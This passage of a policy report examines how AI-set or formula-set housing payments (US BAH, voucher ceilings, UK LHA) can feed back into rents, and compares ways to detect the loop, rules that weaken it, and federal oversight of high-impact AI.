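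One of their solutions is to score only the bias, after subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable variation. For an average rent, the same idea gives

(average sampled rent − rate)² − sample variance ÷ number of homes.

In the steering example, the expected score is 625 at a rate of $1,531 and zero at $1,500. Lower scores are better, so overpaying no longer improves the score. The formula works on average even with a small sample, but any one result can be misleading. With 40 homes and a standard deviation of $200, the sample average is typically off by about $32, more than the $25 gap the agency is trying to detect. The agency would need to combine results from many areas or years.

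Scoring only the bias removes the forecaster's reason to make a false forecast for a rate that the agency never pays, but it does not penalise such a forecast. To check all the forecasts, officials would have to give every candidate rate some chance of being used.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another approach, training models to compete so that one's gain is the other's loss. If two housing models forecast the same rents and each is scored on how far it beats the other, neither gains by making the market easier to predict, because that helps both equally. In toy experiments, the decision-maker's results kept improving with competition but stopped improving with ordinary training, even though ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts of what happened. No one appears to have tried this with prices in a real market.

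Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would keep a prediction's consequences from affecting its score. They propose training on a fixed dataset and never choosing between models by their errors after deployment, which would rule out the selection that caused problems in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The model could still predict what would happen if someone published a particular forecast.

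A separate program would check each forecast before its release to see whether it would still be right once people had seen it. If several forecasts passed, the program would choose among them by explicit rules that people could audit. For housing, officials might tell it to choose the lowest rate that passed the check and met their standard for adequate housing. The proposal is a theoretical argument with demanding assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet specified a complete method for preparing the training data.

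Allowing for a forecast's own effects can make it more accurate. In *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a model that took its own prediction into account was sometimes dramatically more accurate on breast cancer data with simulated effects. The paper uses this result to warn against deploying such models naively, because greater accuracy does not show that the outcome is good.

Bengio and colleagues' rule applies within a single round of training. They allow later rounds to train on observations made after deployment, as ordinary evidence about the world. A housing agency could follow the rule exactly, retrain on each year's rents, and still arrive at $1,575 in the town with the new employer.

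## How to tell whether the loop exists

Once a payment rate has settled, it matches the measured rent whether or not landlords are responding to it, so checking its accuracy can't show whether the loop exists. Finding high rents where the rate is high can't show this either, because any accurate rate would also be high where rents are high.

Suppose local wages and housing supply alone would put the rent at $1,000 in one town and $2,000 in another. The agency sets its rates at exactly those amounts, and landlords add 10 cents to the rent for each dollar of the rate, so rents come out at $1,100 and $2,200. An analyst could conclude that each dollar of the rate raises rents by $1.10, or that the rate has no effect and rents depend only on local conditions. Both explanations fit the data as well as the true 10-cent effect does. Data from more towns would not distinguish them if the agency used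 the same formula everywhere.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. If a prediction is a fixed function of facts that also affect the outcome, the prediction's own effect cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions. In their simulation, built on US census data about incomes, a model given both people's details and the earlier predictions attributed the outcome entirely to the predictions. When the formula that produced the predictions changed, this model did worse than one that did not use them.

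To isolate the loop, an analyst therefore needs rates that differ for some reason other than local rents.

### Corrections and boundaries

Sudden corrections can provide such differences. When the US housing department corrected years of errors in its fair market rents in 2005, ceilings jumped in some places and fell in others, mostly because of those errors. Comparing these places works only if rents in the ones with large upward corrections were not going to grow faster anyway. If the old method had missed local booms, for example, some of those booms may have continued after the correction. Rents from the years before can show whether they were already growing at different rates.

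The analyst also has to measure how rents respond using different data from the data used to correct the rate. If a survey happens to estimate the median rent at $1,600 when it is really $1,500, the rate goes up by $100. The next survey will probably give a lower figure, which makes it look as if the higher rate reduced rents.

Another test is to compare rents on either side of a boundary between rate areas, where the homes and nearby jobs can be similar but the rates differ. If rents jump at the boundary, the rate is a likely cause, provided that school districts or local taxes don't change there too. But if voucher holders move to the side with the higher rate, rents rise there and fall on the side they left, so the jump exaggerates the effect on the market as a whole. If other tenants then move the opposite way to escape the higher rents, the jump shrinks.

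This comparison suits ZIP-code voucher ceilings and the British LHA, because both depend on where the home is. It suits BAH less well, because that rate depends on where the member is stationed. According to the Department of Defense review, 8 per cent of members commute from a neighbouring housing area, usually one with lower rates. They keep the rate for their duty station, so landlords near the boundary may have tenants on both rates.

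An agency could create a similar comparison by rounding every rate to, say, the nearest $100. Towns with estimates of $1,549 and $1,551 would then get rates of $1,500 and $1,600, though their rents should otherwise be almost the same. With a loop gain of 0.1, their rents would differ by about $10. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that steps like these can identify the effect of a prediction if everything else changes smoothly. If the rate's effect depends on local conditions, the result holds only for towns close to a step, and there may be too few of those to detect a $10 difference.

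### Rents that cluster at the rate

If landlords aim for the published rate, more homes than expected should rent for exactly that amount. Such a cluster is weak evidence unless it moves when the rate changes, because many rents are close to the median anyway and landlords like round numbers. BAH also covers utilities, so a landlord aiming for a $2,500 allowance might ask for $2,300.

Advertised rents would be better evidence of what landlords are doing than the survey in CNA's *Evaluation of Basic Allowance for Housing Adequacy Standards Executive Summary* (2026). The survey would still be a good place to look because it covers every housing area, but recipients can themselves produce a cluster of rents near their allowance by looking for homes that cost what they receive.

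Even a clear cluster is little help in judging how strong the loop is. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rented homes near a base rent for almost exactly the allowance, when a smooth spread of rents would put only 60 there. If the owners of the extra 40 each raised their rent by $50 to match the allowance, the average rent has risen by only $2. If they lowered their rents to match it, the allowance has reduced the average.

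### Homes with and without programme tenants

Analysts could also compare rent increases in homes with and without programme tenants. This would show how much more landlords raise rents for recipients, but not how much the payment raises rents for everyone. Suppose a $100 increase in the rate raises recipients' rents by $46 and other rents by $10. The comparison gives 36 cents per dollar, while the loop gain at a programme share of 10 per cent is 13.6 cents per dollar. If all rents rose by $20, the comparison would give zero, but the loop gain would be 20 cents per dollar.

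The two kinds of home may also differ in ways that affect rent growth. For instance, a landlord might rent only the older flats in a building to voucher holders and renovate the others.

### Changing rates at random

Assigning rate changes at random would remove most of these problems. Suppose the department raised BAH by 5 per cent in 150 randomly chosen housing areas and lowered it by 5 per cent in the other 150. Any difference in rents between the two groups would then come from the rates or from chance.

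The survey's accuracy determines how large a difference the department could detect. The official target, a median within 10 per cent of the true one with 95 per cent confidence, is a margin of 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 10 ÷ 1.96, or 5.1 per cent. For the difference between the two groups' averages, it is

5.1 × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.59 per cent.

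The groups' rates differ by 10 per cent, and rates are close to rents, so a loop gain of φ makes rents differ by about 10φ per cent. A gain of 0.05 shifts rents by 0.5 per cent, which is less than one standard error, so the experiment would usually miss it. A gain of 0.3 shifts them by 3 per cent, or about five standard errors.

This is optimistic because it counts only sampling error. Rents differ greatly between areas, so the department would have to compare each area with its own rents a year earlier, which adds the error of a second survey. Rent growth also varies between areas. If its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error rises to about 1.0 per cent.

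| Loop gain | Difference in rents | Chance of detecting it, sampling error only | Chance of detecting it, comparing changes with uneven growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 per cent | 14 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 0.15 | 1.5 per cent | 72 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 0.30 | 3.0 per cent | Over 99 per cent | 84 per cent |

A one-year experiment would probably not detect the loop even if it existed, because the estimate would have a margin of about 20 cents per dollar either way, and the rough figures for Oahu were 3 cents across the island and 12 cents near a base. The experiment could still rule out a strong loop. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 5 cents per dollar, the department would need about 3,300 areas, even if sampling were the only source of error. Surveying more homes in each area would reduce the sampling error but not the error from uneven growth.

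Two things could make the loop look weaker than it is. Families might move between areas with different rates and spread the effect over both groups. To limit this, the department could draw lots for whole clusters of neighbouring areas, but that would leave fewer units to compare. Landlords might also ignore a change they know will end in December, though they would respond to a permanent one.

### Whether it is fair to randomise pay

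On an allowance of $2,500, the two groups' payments would differ by $250 a month, and members cannot choose where the military sends them. In CNA's (2026) survey, 70 per cent were already dissatisfied with BAH, and only 10 per cent felt that it fully covered their basic monthly housing expenses. The objection is stronger for vouchers, where a lower ceiling could force a poor family to move.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often have good reason not to randomise, including the welfare of the people affected. In their example, regulation bars a lender from assigning interest rates at random to learn who will repay. US law ties BAH to the cost of adequate housing, so the department would probably need permission from Congress to randomise the rates.

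The cut would be less visible than it sounds. In a year like 2026, when rates rose by 4.2 per cent on average, a rate 5 per cent below normal would be only about 1 per cent below the previous year's. Members who stayed in place would keep their old rate, so most of them would miss a raise rather than take a cut, but new arrivals would get the lower rate.

The department could avoid cuts by raising rates in half the areas and leaving the rest alone. That would cost about $750 million a year, and because the gap between the groups would be half as large, a loop would have to be twice as strong for the experiment to detect it. Raising and lowering rates by only 1 per cent would be too small a change, because even a loop gain of 0.3 would then produce a difference in rents of only 0.6 per cent between the groups, about one standard error.

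If the department were going to adopt a new method anyway, it could draw lots to decide which areas switch first. Everyone would end up under the same rules, which seems much easier to defend. But the department could compare areas that had switched with areas that hadn't only until the last ones switched, and it would detect little unless the new rates differed substantially from the old ones.

Chance already affects members' pay through errors in the survey. With a standard error of 5 per cent, sampling error typically moves a rate by about as much as the experiment would, before the department smooths the results. GAO reported in 2021 that 788 of 1,806 combinations of location and housing type had fewer sampled homes than the department's minimum target, so many errors are probably larger.

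The department could study the accidental errors already in its surveys before it creates any new ones. Suppose two areas both have a true median rent of $2,000, but one survey gives $2,080 and the other $1,920. With a loop gain of 0.1, rents the next year should be $16 higher in the first area than in the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention measurement noise as a possible way to identify a prediction's effect when its structure is understood. The analyst would need a second, better measure of rents to tell which surveys had come out too high. The next survey would also have to use different homes, because the same homes could carry the same error forward. The department holds the records for such a study, but they include proprietary data that outside researchers cannot see.

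### Predicting from past predictions

Randomness and rounding can help identify a prediction's effect, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that it can also be identified when the model is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. Suppose that without the payment, rents in towns with low, middling and high wages would be $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000, rising in equal steps. The agency pays $1,000, $1,600 and $2,400, so its second step is $200 larger than its first. Actual rents are $1,100, $1,660 and $2,240, so their second step is $20 larger than their first. Since rents would otherwise rise in equal steps, only the rate could have caused the extra $20, and the loop gain is 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1.

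The calculation assumes that rents would have risen in equal steps without the payment. If scarce housing had put the third town's rent at $2,020 without the payment, the same calculation would give 0.2. The method is also less useful when the rent model is good, because the more closely the rate follows the pattern in rents, the harder it is to separate the rate's effect from that pattern.

The three approaches worked on census records to which the researchers had added simulated effects. With 200,000 records, even slight random noise in the predictions was enough for the approaches to work. A housing agency could not count on this, because homes in one area share a market and a set of rates. Its effective sample size is closer to 300, the number of areas, than to 200,000, however many rents it collects. The theory also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome,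 which is not true of tenants competing for the same flats.

The researchers recommend recording every prediction along with its outcome, which takes little effort. For BAH, that would mean keeping the model's original figure as well as the rate the department paid after smoothing.

Such effects can be hard to measure outside a simulation. For example, from 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of data and found that the scoring system might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but could not rule out that it had no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically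 recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

### Measuring a system's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how far an organisation can change the behaviour of the people its system affects. Applied to rents, it is

performative power = the largest value, over all permitted rates, of the average absolute change in rent.

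If the department can move the rate by up to $200 and every rent responds by 13.6 cents per dollar, its performative power is $27.20 a month. Increases and decreases do not cancel out in this measure. In the earlier example, where half of all rents rise by 10 cents per dollar and half fall by 10 cents, the performative power is $20 a month even though the loop gain is zero.

The effect of any one rate change gives a minimum for how much the rate can shift prices, so there is no need to test every possible rate. Hardt and colleagues used this reasoning to reinterpret an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advert got 0.48 more clicks per 100 views in the first position than in the second, a difference equal to 21 per cent of the second position's normal click rate. They treat high power to shift outcomes as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. For example, a payment increase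 that got families into better homes would also change what they pay.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power with an experiment. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and they made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent, or by 66 per cent when adverts or shopping boxes also appeared.

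The researchers did not need Google's cooperation, since the extension changed only what the participants saw. Outsiders could not test a housing payment this way, because only the government can change what it pays. They could still calculate a minimum from a past correction to the rates.

### Detecting changes that a model causes

In their 2023 survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner called for tests that could detect a prediction's influence without fully identifying its effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, CheckerBoard, for models that sort cases into two classes. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern in which one group of cases gets the first label and another gets the second, and the groups swap labels after a set period. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever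 it gets a particular label, the predictions are probably the cause, because an outside trend would be unlikely to reverse on the same schedule.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on simulated streams of 100,000 cases and on three real datasets with artificial feedback added. It worked almost perfectly on the drinking water and loan data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on the credit card data, in which only 0.172 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without feedback. They call this promising, but that rate seems high given that they set the statistical test to a 1 per cent threshold.

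A standard detector that checks for rising errors missed the feedback in every test, because the feedback could make the model more accurate. Another standard detector, which checks the data for changes, did better than CheckerBoard in some tests but could not distinguish changes caused by the model from those with other causes. CheckerBoard worked less well when the model had already brought the data to a stable state, so it would be best to start testing before a new housing rate settles.

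The closest equivalent for housing would be to give each area a higher rate one year and a lower one the next. This is fairer than a fixed split because every area gets about the same over two years. But if landlords reset only 30 per cent of rents each year, much of the response to one rate would remain when the next took effect. Yearly swaps would then capture only 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.7), or about 18 per cent, of the long-run effect, and a loop gain of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.05. The BAH survey should capture more of the effect because it covers only vacant homes. Longer periods would also help, but members would have to wait longer for the higher rate.

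CheckerBoard requires deliberately wrong predictions, and its inventors accept that some settings will need another method. Later work has tried to keep models working despite the changes they cause. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses neural networks to map altered data back towards their original pattern. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, this needs plenty of clean data and works less well if the direction of the change shifts. For a housing payment, clean data would be rents that the payment had not affected, which the agency lacks. No one appears to have tried any of these machine-learning methods on a public housing payment.

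## Payment rules that weaken the loop

To weaken the loop, a housing agency can change which rents it measures, how it turns them into a rate, or how often it recalculates the rate. The linear rent model shows roughly what each change would achieve. The examples use the largest loop gain calculated earlier, 0.136. In that case, recipients occupy a tenth of the homes, and each extra dollar on the rate raises their rents by 46 cents and everyone else's by 10 cents. The table shows what happens after outside forces raise all rents by $100.

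| Payment rule | Final rise in the rate | Final rise in the average rent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay last year's average rent | $116 | $116 | $0 |
| The same, leaving out recipients' homes | $111 | $115 | $4 |
| Pay the average of the last two years | $116 | $116 | $0 |
| Subtract the feedback, correctly estimated | $100 | $114 | $14 |
| Freeze the rate | $0 | $100 | $100 |

In this model, cutting the rate by a dollar lowers the average rent by only 13.6 cents, so a rule that holds the rate down leaves recipients to pay most of the difference.

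### Leaving out recipients' homes

Excluding recipients' rents from the measurement lowers the final rise in the rate by only $5, because other tenants' rents respond to the rate too. If only recipients' rents responded, excluding them would hold the rise at exactly $100.

Excluding recipients' homes from the data also makes more difference where the programme is large. Suppose half the tenants near a military base receive the allowance, and the 46-cent and 10-cent effects still apply. The rate rises by $139 if the data include recipients' homes, with a loop gain of 0.28, but by only $111, as before, if they are excluded. However, excluding them would leave officials with half as many homes to measure, and many BAH samples are already too small. The spillover would probably also be larger near a base, because recipients would account for more of the demand.

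### Averaging several years

Averaging delays the increase without making it smaller.

| Year after the outside increase | Rise in the rate, using last year's rents | Rise in the rate, using a two-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | $113.60 | $103.40 |
| 3 | $115.45 | $110.43 |
| 4 | $115.70 | $114.54 |

Both columns approach $115.74. In the first year, the averaged rate is $57 below the average rent, compared with $14 under the simpler rule.

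The better reason to average is to reduce survey error. If each survey has a standard error of 5.1 per cent, averaging two independent surveys reduces it to 3.6 per cent. That would make BAH less erratic from year to year, which may be worth some delay, but it would not reduce the loop's final effect on rents.

### Subtracting the feedback

An agency could instead estimate how much its own rate has added to rents and take that amount off:

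next year's rate = measured rent − estimated loop gain × (this year's rate − reference rate).

Here the reference is the rate before the outside increase, so the formula sets the payment at the counterfactual rent. If the estimate is correct, the rate rises by $100 in the first year and stays there. The average rent still rises by $113.60, so a recipient whose home rents for the average has to cover about $14 of the increase.

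Recipients would lose less from the correction than the government would save. Compared with a rule that pays last year's average rent, each recipient gets $15.74 less a month but pays $7.24 less in rent, a net loss of $8.50. This assumes that every recipient gets the full rate, as with BAH. Each tenant outside the programme saves $1.57 a month, and there are nine of them for every recipient. Landlords lose about $21 a month per recipient.

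The deduction grows as rents rise unless the agency keeps updating the reference rate, which restores most of the feedback. If outside forces raise rents by $60 a year for ten years and the agency never updates the rate, the deduction reaches about $80 a month.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the loop gain. If the estimate is wrong, the result is

final rise in the rate = $100 ÷ (1 − true loop gain + estimated loop gain).

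| Estimated loop gain (true value 0.136) | Final rise in the rate | Average rent minus rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.064 | $125 | −$8 |
| 0 | $116 | $0 |
| 0.05 | $109 | $5 |
| 0.136 | $100 | $14 |
| 0.336 | $83 | $28 |

The highest and lowest estimates are each 0.2 from the true value, which is about the margin of error of the one-year experiment with 300 housing areas. With an estimate that rough, the correction could do more harm than the loop. If landlords did not respond to the rate at all, subtracting feedback at 0.136 would raise the rate by $88 when rents rose by $100.

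An agency that worried more about underpaying than overpaying could deliberately choose a low estimate. An estimate of 0.05 would remove two-fifths of what the loop adds to the rate and leave recipients about $5 short.

### How quickly the rate should follow the market

The final rise does not depend on how often the agency updates the rate. More frequent updates bring forward both the original $100 and the $16 that the loop adds. Slow updating is an expensive way to restrain the loop, because a year's delay in paying the $100 costs each recipient $1,200, while the loop's whole effect on the rate is worth $189 a year.

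Such a delay cost service members who moved in 2021 and 2022 money. In San Diego, the department cut the E-5 rate for members with dependents by 2.6 per cent in January 2022, although Zillow's rent index had risen 17.9 per cent in a year, according to CNA's figures in the Department of Defense review. In January 2023, the department raised the rate by 32.1 per cent. Dickstein's *Pentagon Should Update BAH Calculations to Insulate Against Large Rental Price Spikes* describes a study for the Army by the research organisation RAND that found gaps of as much as 40 per cent between BAH and Zillow's estimates around some bases.

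RAND's analysts suggested that delay might not be the only cause. As vacancies became scarce, the homes still on the market may have been worse than usual. That would have lowered the rents recorded in the survey, and running the same survey more often would not fix the problem.

CNA considered four ways to make BAH respond faster:

- The department could update rates twice a year. The law lets BAH change only when basic pay does, so Congress would have to agree. Even doubling the cost of the survey contract, about $1.7 million a year, would be trivial beside the allowance itself.
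- Congress could let officials raise rates in particular areas when rents jump, as it did for disaster areas after Hurricane Katrina.
- The department could add expected inflation to each year's rates.
- It could use commercial rent indices to adjust rates between surveys.

All four would cost more, and twice-yearly or ad hoc increases would also be hard to budget for. CNA put the cost of an overall 5 per cent increase at nearly $1.5 billion in 2024. To offset the added cost, the department could raise members' notional share of housing costs from 5 to 8 per cent, which would save about 3 per cent of BAH spending. It could also limit special increases to members who had just moved, since those with an existing lease are less exposed to a sudden rise in rent.

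In a companion study, CNA proposes surveying only a quarter of the housing areas each year. In the other three years, an area's allowance would follow HUD's estimate of the change in local median rents. CNA wanted to make the rates less volatile, but the proposal would probably also weaken the loop. Service members probably account for a smaller share of the renters in HUD's data than of the people who rent vacant homes near a base, so an increase in their rents would affect the allowance less until the next survey.

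Forecasting could remove the lag altogether, but the feedback between the rate and rents would then take full effect at once. A perfect forecast would have to include landlords' response to the new rate, so it would raise the rate by $115.74 in a single step.

No one has shown that such forecasts are good enough. In January 2025, CNA wrote that HUD had begun to forecast rents but did "not yet have confidence in its ability to do so". HUD uses forecasts anyway, because the law requires it to bring FMRs up to date for the year in which they apply. For the 2027 rates, HUD considered models based on national data, local data and past rents alone, and for each area picked the one with the smallest error.

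HUD has not committed to updating FMRs more often. When a commenter asked for revisions every three or six months, HUD said it would weigh the need against its resources. It also explained that private rent data cannot replace the census survey because they do not cover every area or represent the whole market, and some sources include only large apartment projects. A machine-learning model trained on the private data would have the same gaps, however often HUD retrained it.

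Faster updates may speed up the loop less than they seem to, because landlords also take time to respond. If landlords reset 30 per cent of rents a year, even a rate that continuously followed the average rent would take more than two years to add half of the loop's $16. A rate based on rents for vacant homes, such as BAH, could add that amount sooner.

### Britain's frozen rates

Freezing the payment rate stops the loop, because a change in rents no longer changes the payment. It also means recipients must pay the full amount of any rent increase themselves.

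Britain ended the automatic link between LHA and market rents in 2012 and has frozen the rates in nine of the past 14 years, according to *Saving private renters*, a September 2026 report by the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank. The latest freeze followed a return to the 30th percentile of local rents in April 2024. On 28 October 2026, the work and pensions secretary confirmed that LHA would stay frozen in 2027–28, while most working-age benefits would rise by 3.5 per cent (McFadden, 2026, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*).

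*Autumn budget 2026* (Geraghty, 2026) reports that rents have risen by an average of 23.3 per cent since Local Housing Allowance (LHA) rates increased in 2024. LHA rates have not changed since then, so they cannot have caused this rise, apart from any delayed response to the 2024 increase.

The Resolution Foundation puts the shortfall for a low-income family in a typical two-bedroom home at £158 a month. The charities Crisis and Citizens Advice put it at £403 and found that LHA would cover only 1.9 per cent of private rental homes (Geraghty (2026), in *Just 2 out of every 100 rental homes affordable on housing benefit*). Their figure is probably higher because they looked at homes on the market, which tend to cost more than homes already let.

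Some families can't make up the difference and lose their homes. Councils then have to house many of them in temporary accommodation. In spring 2026 a record 135,580 households were living in it, including 177,530 children, according to McCulloch and Elliott's (2026) briefing for the anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, *How rent controls reduce the cost of Local Housing Allowance uprating*. The freeze did not cause all of this, since England also has too few social homes. But councils end up spending some of what the Treasury saves on LHA.

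A freeze also affects similar families differently depending on where they live. Rents in Colchester had risen by about 28 per cent since officials last measured them for LHA, compared with 14 per cent in Canterbury, according to *Freezes in housing support once again widen geographic disparities for low-income renters* (2025) by the IFS, an economic research institute. A family whose home had been at the 30th percentile of local rents would now be £227 a month short in Colchester but £82 short in Canterbury. The IFS sees no rationale for the difference and calls the pattern of freezes and occasional resets "incoherent policy design".

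### The case for restoring the link

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has complained that housing benefit is being "forced to chase rents in the private rented sector" (quoted in Ford, 2026, *Questions over link between welfare and rent increases*). The worry is reasonable in principle, but the latest evidence suggests the effect is small. The Resolution Foundation estimates that when Local Housing Allowance went up in 2024, landlords at the lower end of the market captured about 10p of each extra pound.

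That matches Brewer and colleagues' estimate for the cuts that began in 2011, but is more useful here because it comes from an increase. The share of low-income private renters whose LHA fell short of their rent also dropped, from 67 per cent just before the 2024 increase to 46 per cent a year later. If landlords had taken all the extra money, that share should hardly have changed.

The Resolution Foundation campaigns for a return to the link, so the estimate deserves checking. The National Residential Landlords Association broadly agrees with it, though landlords would benefit from higher rates. Ben Beadle, who runs the association, said its analysis showed that raising the frozen rates "does not lead to an explosion in private sector rents".

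Suppose each £1 added to the Local Housing Allowance (LHA) rate raises the rents that officials measure by 10p, a loop gain of 0.10. If outside forces then add £100 to rents, a linked rate and rents both end up about £111 higher. If the rate is frozen, rents rise by only £100. This saves tenants about £11 in rent, but those who depend on LHA must cover the £100 themselves.

The government's stated reasons for the freeze are mainly financial. Stephen Timms, a work and pensions minister, told an MP in November that the department had considered poverty, existing welfare support, its other priorities and the public finances. He added that the 2024 increase had cost £7 billion over five years, according to UK Parliament's *Local Housing Allowance* (2026). Renters whose allowance falls short of their rent can apply to their council for extra help from a separate fund.

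The IFS estimates that restoring the link would cost about £1.5 billion a year at first, and the Resolution Foundation estimates £2 billion by the end of the Parliament. The Resolution Foundation suggests that, if necessary, the government could pay for it by withdrawing Universal Credit faster as people earn more. McCulloch and Elliott say that some studies show the change could pay for itself. The IFS expects some savings on temporary accommodation but warns that the cost could rise if tenants move to more expensive homes or landlords charge more.

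The budget forecasts make the freeze look cheaper than it is likely to be, because they assume it will last forever. Any return to the link therefore counts as new spending, even though governments have already had to raise the rates twice since 2020. The Resolution Foundation (2025) calls this a "fiscal fiction".

A government that wants to spend less could keep LHA linked to rents, but at a lower level. The IFS estimates that LHA could follow the 10th percentile of rents, or 75 per cent of the median, at no immediate extra cost. Some families would get less than now, though the government could protect their current payments for a time.

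Paying 75 per cent of the median would also weaken the loop, because each extra pound of measured rent would add only 75p to the rate. In the dollar example, the loop would add about $9 to the rate instead of $16. Setting the rate at the 10th percentile would not necessarily weaken the loop, since the lowest rents might respond to the payment just as strongly.

In *Keeping Pace?* (2026), the Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the government on benefits, recommends a published annual review of every benefit rate and cap. It warns that a long freeze "is not necessarily a neutral act". But it does not argue for automatic increases, and it accepts that ministers may have good reasons to keep a payment unchanged.

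### Rent control and more housing

McCulloch and Elliott would restore the link and limit rent increases to inflation at the same time, during a tenancy and when a new tenant moves in. They calculate that a limit starting in 2027–28 would cut the cost of the link by 40 per cent, or £1.1 billion, in 2030–31. Low-income renters who receive no benefits would be 10 per cent better off. To help landlords with mortgages, they would bring back tax relief on mortgage interest and pay for it by charging National Insurance, a payroll tax, on rental income.

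An effective limit on rent increases would stop landlords from raising rents in response to LHA, but most of the saving would come from holding down increases that LHA did not cause. If other factors would have added £100 to rents and the limit allowed £40, both rents and the rate would rise by £40, leaving recipients no shortfall to cover.

If more people want homes at the controlled rent than there are homes to let, a family might find nothing even when LHA exactly matches the 30th percentile. The shortage would get worse if landlords sold their properties, but McCulloch and Elliott expect only a small minority of landlords to be financially exposed.

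More housing would reduce both the original rent increase and the feedback. Suppose the outside rise of $100 comes from higher demand in a city with Miami's supply elasticity of 0.60 and a demand elasticity of 0.7. With the average American supply elasticity of 1.75, the same demand would raise rents by only 53 per cent as much ((0.60 + 0.7) ÷ (1.75 + 0.7)), or $53, and the spillover to other tenants would fall from 10 cents to about 5. Even if landlords still raised recipients' rents by 46 cents for each dollar, the rate would end up $59 higher instead of $116, and the average rent would rise by no more than the rate.

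Governments can change a payment formula faster than they can change how readily builders respond, though they can also pay for homes directly. According to UK Parliament, the British government is providing an extra £1.5 billion for about 10,000 homes in England, or about £150,000 each. This adds to existing plans and brings its ten-year programme to more than £40 billion. Aldridge (2026) notes in *Housing Outlook Q3 2026* that 1.3 million households are on council waiting lists. Homes at social rents need more upfront subsidy than other affordable housing.

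Restoring the link would cost £2 billion a year. At £150,000 a home, that money could instead pay for about 13,000 homes a year, but LHA limits the support of 1.9 million households. Building therefore cannot replace the payment any time soon, though each home would last for decades. In the meantime, a programme can direct extra money to areas with spare homes, much as the ZIP-code ceilings in Dallas directed money to better neighbourhoods.

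Tenants who move from private flats to council homes also leave the loop. LHA does not normally apply to council homes, and the government limits social landlords' yearly rent increases to inflation plus 1 percentage point, so these tenants no longer need a payment that follows market rents.

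## Who should check an AI-set rate

US law already provides for some oversight of BAH, but Congress did not direct any of it at the allowance's effect on rents. Section 624, which mandated the BAH study, also requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a clear explanation of how the department sets the rates. According to the text in AGORA, the explanation must cover the method and the types of data, and the department must update it at least once a year.

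The Secretary must also brief the House and Senate Armed Services Committees every year until the study ends. The first briefing was due by 16 June 2026, more than three months before the deadline for seeking a contractor, so there may have been little to report.

The contractor needs expertise in machine learning and access to local rental data, and must not have "participated in anticompetitive price-fixing in a real estate market". The law does not specify who decides whether a company meets that description, or whether a settlement counts. RealPage, for example, settled with the Justice Department without admitting wrongdoing. The bar also covers only the study, so section 624 would not stop the department from later hiring another company to run the model. The bar might also not apply to a firm that only sold data to the contractor.

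Congress asked the researchers to look at affordability and commuting times, but not at whether their proposed rates would move rents. The researchers could still study this, and the Secretary could make it easier through the choice of housing areas. The law lists location, rank, dependents and economic conditions among the factors to consider, but allows others. Adding the military's share of local tenants and the ease of building new homes would give later researchers a better chance of measuring the feedback between rates and rents where it is likely to be strongest.

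### Federal rules for high-impact AI

A memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memo requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's access to housing or critical government services. Agencies were still working under it in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

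The memo does not mention housing allowances, but an AI-set BAH rate would probably qualify as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it determines the terms of federal employment, including pay. The department might argue that military service is not federal employment in this sense, but the allowance would still affect access to housing.

The status of voucher ceilings is less clear. OMB's presumption covers decisions on requests for benefits and on whether people remain eligible, but not how much a programme pays. The general definition could still apply, since the ceiling affects which homes a family can rent.

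Under the memo, even the simplest machine-learning model counts as AI, but a formula that officials write themselves does not. Replacing last year's median with a basic trained model could therefore trigger new safeguards, although either method can shift the rents it is meant to measure.

Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". It must also write an impact assessment that covers the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must watch for changes in the system, its data and the conditions in which people use it. If the agency does not follow these rules, it must stop using the system.

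An agency could do all this without looking for the loop. For instance, if an agency has no access to a vendor's model, OMB suggests querying it and observing the results. The department would learn what rate the model gives for San Diego, but not what landlords there would charge once the department paid it. The monitoring requirement is more promising, because rents that rise in response to the rate are a change in the data. However, the memo does not require the agency to find out why the change happened.

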